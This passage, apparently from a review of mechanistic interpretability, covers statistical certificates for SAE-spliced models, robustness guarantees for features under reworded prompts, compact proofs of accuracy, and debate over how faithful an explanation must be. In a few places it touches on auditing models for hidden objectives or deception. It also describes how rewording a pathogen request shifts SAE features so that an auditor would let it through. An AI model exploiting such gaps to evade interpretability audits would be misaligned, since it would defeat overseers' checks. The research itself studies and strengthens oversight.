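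A failed search for a concept is stronger evidence that the concept is absent if the method usually finds it when it is present. Suppose a concept is equally likely to be present or absent, and a method detects it in 60% of the cases where it is present and never reports it falsely. (An SAE described earlier had features for about 60% of London's boroughs.) If the method finds nothing, the probability that the concept is present is 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. With a detection rate of 95%, that probability would be about 5%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate on prompts where they know the concept is present, but such prompts may not exist for a concept like a hidden objective.

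Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that even a faithful dictionary may have too few features to represent an unsafe concept. If the error stays large despite training, they suggest treating that as a sign that the dictionary is too small.

### A certificate for the spliced model

The test with the rare features was part of an attempt to turn splicing results into a statistical guarantee. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use the spliced model to derive an upper bound on the original model's average loss over all text of a given kind. If the SAE loses too much information, the bound becomes too high to be useful.

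They first run the SAE on calibration text and list every feature it uses. The "proxy" is the spliced model with only the listed features available. On separate test text, they measure three quantities:

- Proxy risk is the proxy's average loss.
- The loss gap is the average absolute difference between the original and spliced models' losses on a sequence.
- Support mismatch is the share of sequences that need a feature missing from the list.

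The bound is then

original loss ≤ proxy risk + loss gap + Δ × mismatch + sampling terms.

The original model's loss exceeds the spliced model's by at most the gap between them. The proxy can differ from the spliced model only on sequences with a mismatch, and the bound assumes the largest possible difference, Δ, on each of those. To keep Δ finite, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix every prediction equally with a uniform distribution over tokens, so that no token has a probability near zero. For Llama-3-8B, Δ is 16.97 bits.

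The sampling terms allow for chance in the three measurements. With N test sequences and 95% confidence, they add up to

Δ (2√(ln 60) + √(ln 120)) / √(2N),

which is 0.75 bits for 10,000 sequences and 0.11 bits for 450,000. For an SAE at layer 20, the whole bound with 450,000 sequences is 8.73 + 3.45 + 0.34 + 0.11, or about 12.6 bits. The model's measured loss is 5.29 bits.

A stricter version requires the proxy's sampling term to hold for every possible list of the same size at once. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say this requirement isn't statistically necessary and include it as a stress test. It raises the bound at layer 20 to 16.92 bits.

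A bound passes if it is below the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens in the vocabulary, which is also 16.97 bits. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. The "limit" column shows the bound's value with unlimited test data.

| Layer | Loss gap (bits) | Mismatch | Limit of the bound (bits) | Sequences needed to pass the stricter version | Top-token match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
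| 4 | 10.42 | 0.9% | 26.29 | Never passes | 0.8% |
| 8 | 9.86 | 1.4% | 25.24 | Never passes | 0.0% |
| 12 | 6.84 | 2.0% | 19.32 | Never passes | 14.7% |
| 16 | 5.45 | 5.2% | 17.05 | Never passes | 18.1% |
| 20 | 3.45 | 2.0% | 12.52 | 450,000 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 2.61 | 1.2% | 10.72 | 150,000 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 2.56 | 0.9% | 10.55 | 90,000 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 0.92 | 0.3% | 7.17 | 10,000 | 67.0% |

### What a pass is worth

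Layer 20 passes even though the spliced model's most likely next token differs from the original's 64% of the time. Splicing also lowers accuracy from 63% to 44% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible of four endings, and from 71% to 56% on WinoGrande, where guessing between two options would score 50%.

The pass mark is weak because it only requires the bound to beat uniform guessing, which is a very poor way to predict text. The proxy's loss already includes the damage from splicing, and the bound adds the loss gap on top of that, so the bound is roughly the original loss plus twice the gap. With unlimited data and no mismatch, a gap of up to (16.97 − 5.29)/2, or 5.8 bits, would pass. A rise of 5.8 bits means the typical probability of the correct token, after the mixing, has fallen by a factor of about 57.

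Nearly all of the 450,000 sequences are needed only for the stress test. If the measured quantities stayed the same, the ordinary bound at layer 20 would pass with about 300.

Even layer 16 only just fails. Its proxy risk and loss gap add up to 16.17 bits, so it would pass if the mismatch fell from 5.2% to below 4.7%. More calibration text might lower the mismatch enough, because it adds features to the list. At layer 30, increasing the calibration text from 0.28 million to 2.24 million tokens cut the mismatch from 24.7% to 0.3% and hardly changed the loss gap. Layer 16 could then be certified with a top-token match of 18%.

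The same data could support a more useful guarantee. Applying the sampling formula to the loss gap alone shows, with 95% confidence, that the average gap at layer 30 is below about 1.12 bits. A researcher could compare that figure with a limit chosen in advance for a particular use. The guarantee would still cover only the average, which can hide rare failures.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also ran the SAEs differently from how their developers intended. To make the models comparable, they kept only the 64 most active features in every case. The Llama SAEs were trained with 192 active features, and the GPT-2 and Gemma ones are ReLU SAEs with no fixed number. At layer 30, keeping more features reduced the sample size at which the stricter bound first passed, from about 774,000 sequences with 16 active features to 61,000 with 32, 5,000 with 64 and 1,000 with 128. (The table has 10,000 for this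 layer instead of 5,000 because the comparison between layers used a coarser set of sample sizes.) Some of the damage at the earlier layers may therefore come from using a third of the features that the SAE's training allowed.

### Local error and amplification

An early layer could do badly because its reconstruction is poor or because the many layers after it magnify a small error. To separate these causes, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal passed the original activation and its reconstruction through the next few layers, then compared the resulting probability distributions. The difference after zero or one layer reflects reconstruction quality, and its growth over further layers reflects amplification.

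At layers 4 and 8, the difference was already clear at the start. The next one or two layers amplified it severely, and the KL divergence at the output exceeded 11 bits. At layers 12, 16 and 20, the difference started smaller but grew with depth. At layers 24, 28 and 30, it started small and hardly grew.

The later layers' reconstructions seem both better in themselves and less exposed to amplification. If their only advantage were a shorter path to the output, all layers would have shown similar differences at the start. The evidence that the later reconstructions are better in themselves is weaker, because a language model makes no predictions at its intermediate layers, and distributions obtained there may not be equally meaningful at every depth.

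A better dictionary can fix a poor reconstruction, but where amplification dominates, training the dictionary on its downstream effects may help more. The pattern isn't universal, since the ordinary bound for GPT-2 hardly varied between layers.

### Guarantees for reworded inputs

The certificate covers new text only if that text comes from the same source as the test text. With the list of features fixed, the certificate still passed when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but it failed on sequences made entirely of random tokens. We can't tell from these results whether an explanation of one prompt would still hold if the prompt were reworded.

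Ladner and Althoff study this directly. In their opening example, a request about culturing a pathogen most strongly activates SAE features related to pathogens. After a small change of wording, the strongest features relate to workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

To obtain a guarantee, they take the possible synonyms of each word and construct a region of activation space around the resulting activations. They then use a program that proves properties of neural networks to find a number δ such that no coordinate of the reconstruction is wrong by more than δ anywhere in this region. Searching for large errors also gives a lower limit on the worst error. In GPT-2, both δ and this lower limit rose in later layers, so the larger values of δ there aren't just a result of the prover overestimating the error. Retraining one SAE with the proof in mind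 reduced its δ by about 90%.

Its features were still unstable, however. Of the 20 strongest features on the original wording, only two or three provably stayed in the top 20 on every rewording. Ladner and Althoff think the cause may be GPT-2 itself, whose most likely next token changed for 21% of the single-synonym replacements they tried. A dictionary whose features were always active would be perfectly stable but describe nothing, because an explanation should change when the computation does.

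Each of their guarantees covers one layer. The guarantees would combine into one for the whole model only if each layer's outputs stayed inside the region checked for the next layer. At the GPT-2 layer they examined most closely, that region was about five times too small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to attention, with guarantees about which tokens a model attends to when its input varies within set limits.

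### Proofs built from an explanation

A small worst-case error at one layer doesn't show that the researcher understands what the model does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests understanding by using it to prove that a model reaches a certain accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof short and the proved accuracy close to the true accuracy.

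In one experiment, 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, were trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. Each model attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next lower integer, then copies what it attends to.

Running a model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. An explanation lets the proof skip most of these inputs. For example, if the order of the numbers barely matters, the proof can check the worst order instead of every order. For anything the explanation doesn't cover, the proof has to assume the values that would lower accuracy the most, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation.

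One proof treated the attention head and the direct path around it separately. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3% with about four million times less computation than checking every input. A second proof relied on more of the explanation and needed 16 times less computation than the first, but it guaranteed only 70.2%, because the real weights follow the explanation only approximately. For proofs of the same type and length, the guarantee was generally tighter for models whose weights were closer to the simple pattern in the explanation, so its tightness measures faithfulness, at least in this setting.

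*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity together. Compact proofs avoid a problem with ordinary fidelity scores, which are perfect for a copy of the network. In a proof, the equivalent of copying the network is running it on every input, which gives a perfect bound on its performance but also the longest proof.

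The method can also distinguish between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies it to networks trained to combine two elements of a mathematical group, a set with a rule for combining its members. One explanation was that each neuron gives the same output for whole blocks of elements. In one example, a proof based on this explanation guaranteed at least 0% accuracy, while a proof based on a more detailed one guaranteed 100%. The simpler explanation left too much unexplained to guarantee anything, but the result doesn't show that it is false.

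Of these methods, pessimal ablation comes closest to testing whether an explanation leaves out something important. A proof of 95.3% accuracy means that nothing in the unexplained parts can push accuracy below that level. But the proof covers only the behaviour stated in the theorem, so the unexplained parts could still contain a concept that doesn't affect which number is largest.

Useful guarantees are hard to prove because worst-case errors compound. Gross and colleagues could approximate the attention weights, a product of several matrices, with little error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors in a network don't build up.

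*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to avoid writing a new proof by hand for each model. It starts from a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that reconstructs several layers from one shared set of features. The error bound at layer ℓ is

ε_ℓ = K_ℓ ε_(ℓ−1) + t_ℓ,

where K_ℓ is the most that layer ℓ can stretch any difference in its input, and t_ℓ is the error in predicting that layer's reconstruction from the previous one. This is a worst-case version of the earlier formula for error growth. If K is 2 and t is 0.1 at every layer, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 1.5 after four and 102 after ten. In the paper's experiments, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but too loose for a whole model.

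Making a decomposition easier to prove things about can make it less faithful. Features are harder to reason about one at a time when several act on the same neuron, because the neuron's output depends on their combination. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at each neuron supplied 30% of the total input from features on average. A penalty on the other features raised this to 80%, which made the features easier to reason about separately. But the reconstruction loss rose by 20%, and at the middle layer the reconstruction preserved only about half as much of the model's performance as before.

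### Disagreement about what is enough

Researchers can't prove that an explanation of a large model is faithful, so they have to decide how much faithfulness to accept without proof. Olah considers mechanistic faithfulness essential but expects it to be a matter of degree. A transcoder that captures the true mechanism awkwardly takes more work to understand, which Olah calls "more of a tax", while studying one that captures the wrong mechanism leads to false conclusions. The extra work can be prohibitive, though. An exact copy of an MLP's neurons is completely faithful, but researchers developed transcoders because they couldn't interpret those neurons.

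Jacob Drori, another interpretability researcher, cares about an unfaithful circuit only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. On this view, the earlier section's lookup table, which replaced the two-step Boolean network, is a problem only if it gives a wrong answer. Drori suggested testing it on values other than the +1 and −1 used in training.

Lange and colleagues want an explanation to describe the steps the model actually takes, even when different steps would give the same output on every input. For example, two programs can both multiply correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Lange and colleagues see a transcoder as a way to learn how the original model solved the task, so for them perfect reconstruction isn't enough.

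The disagreement narrows if "new inputs" includes changes made inside the network. If a network multiplies by repeated addition, altering the running total halfway through changes the answer in a way that the school method can't predict. An explanation's steps need to match the model's own if someone wants to edit the model or watch an intermediate step for signs of trouble, but not if they only want to forecast its answers.

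Ameisen and colleagues treat attribution graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening in the original model, which lets them avoid setting a threshold for how faithful the substitute must be. A fairly inaccurate transcoder can still be useful, because a wrong hypothesis can fail the test. But a graph can't provide hypotheses about features the transcoder lacks, so this approach is better suited to claims about what a model does than to claims about what it doesn't do.

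In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld are more doubtful about substitutes. They compare a replacement model to the animals that biologists study in place of the species they care about. They argue that matching behaviour supports only conclusions that behaviour could distinguish from the alternatives. They accept that the Dallas experiment reduces this problem, because the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model. The problem remains, though, because the features the researchers changed belonged to the transcoder.

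They also argue that the standard should rise with the harm a wrong explanation could do. They propose standards for natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in English and score the description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. For exploratory work, they would accept an untested description if its users know how often such descriptions contain invented details. For an audit, they would require the description to pass an intervention test first. But they point out that researchers who suspect deception or a hidden objective have nothing independent to check the description against, unless those researchers planted the objective themselves.
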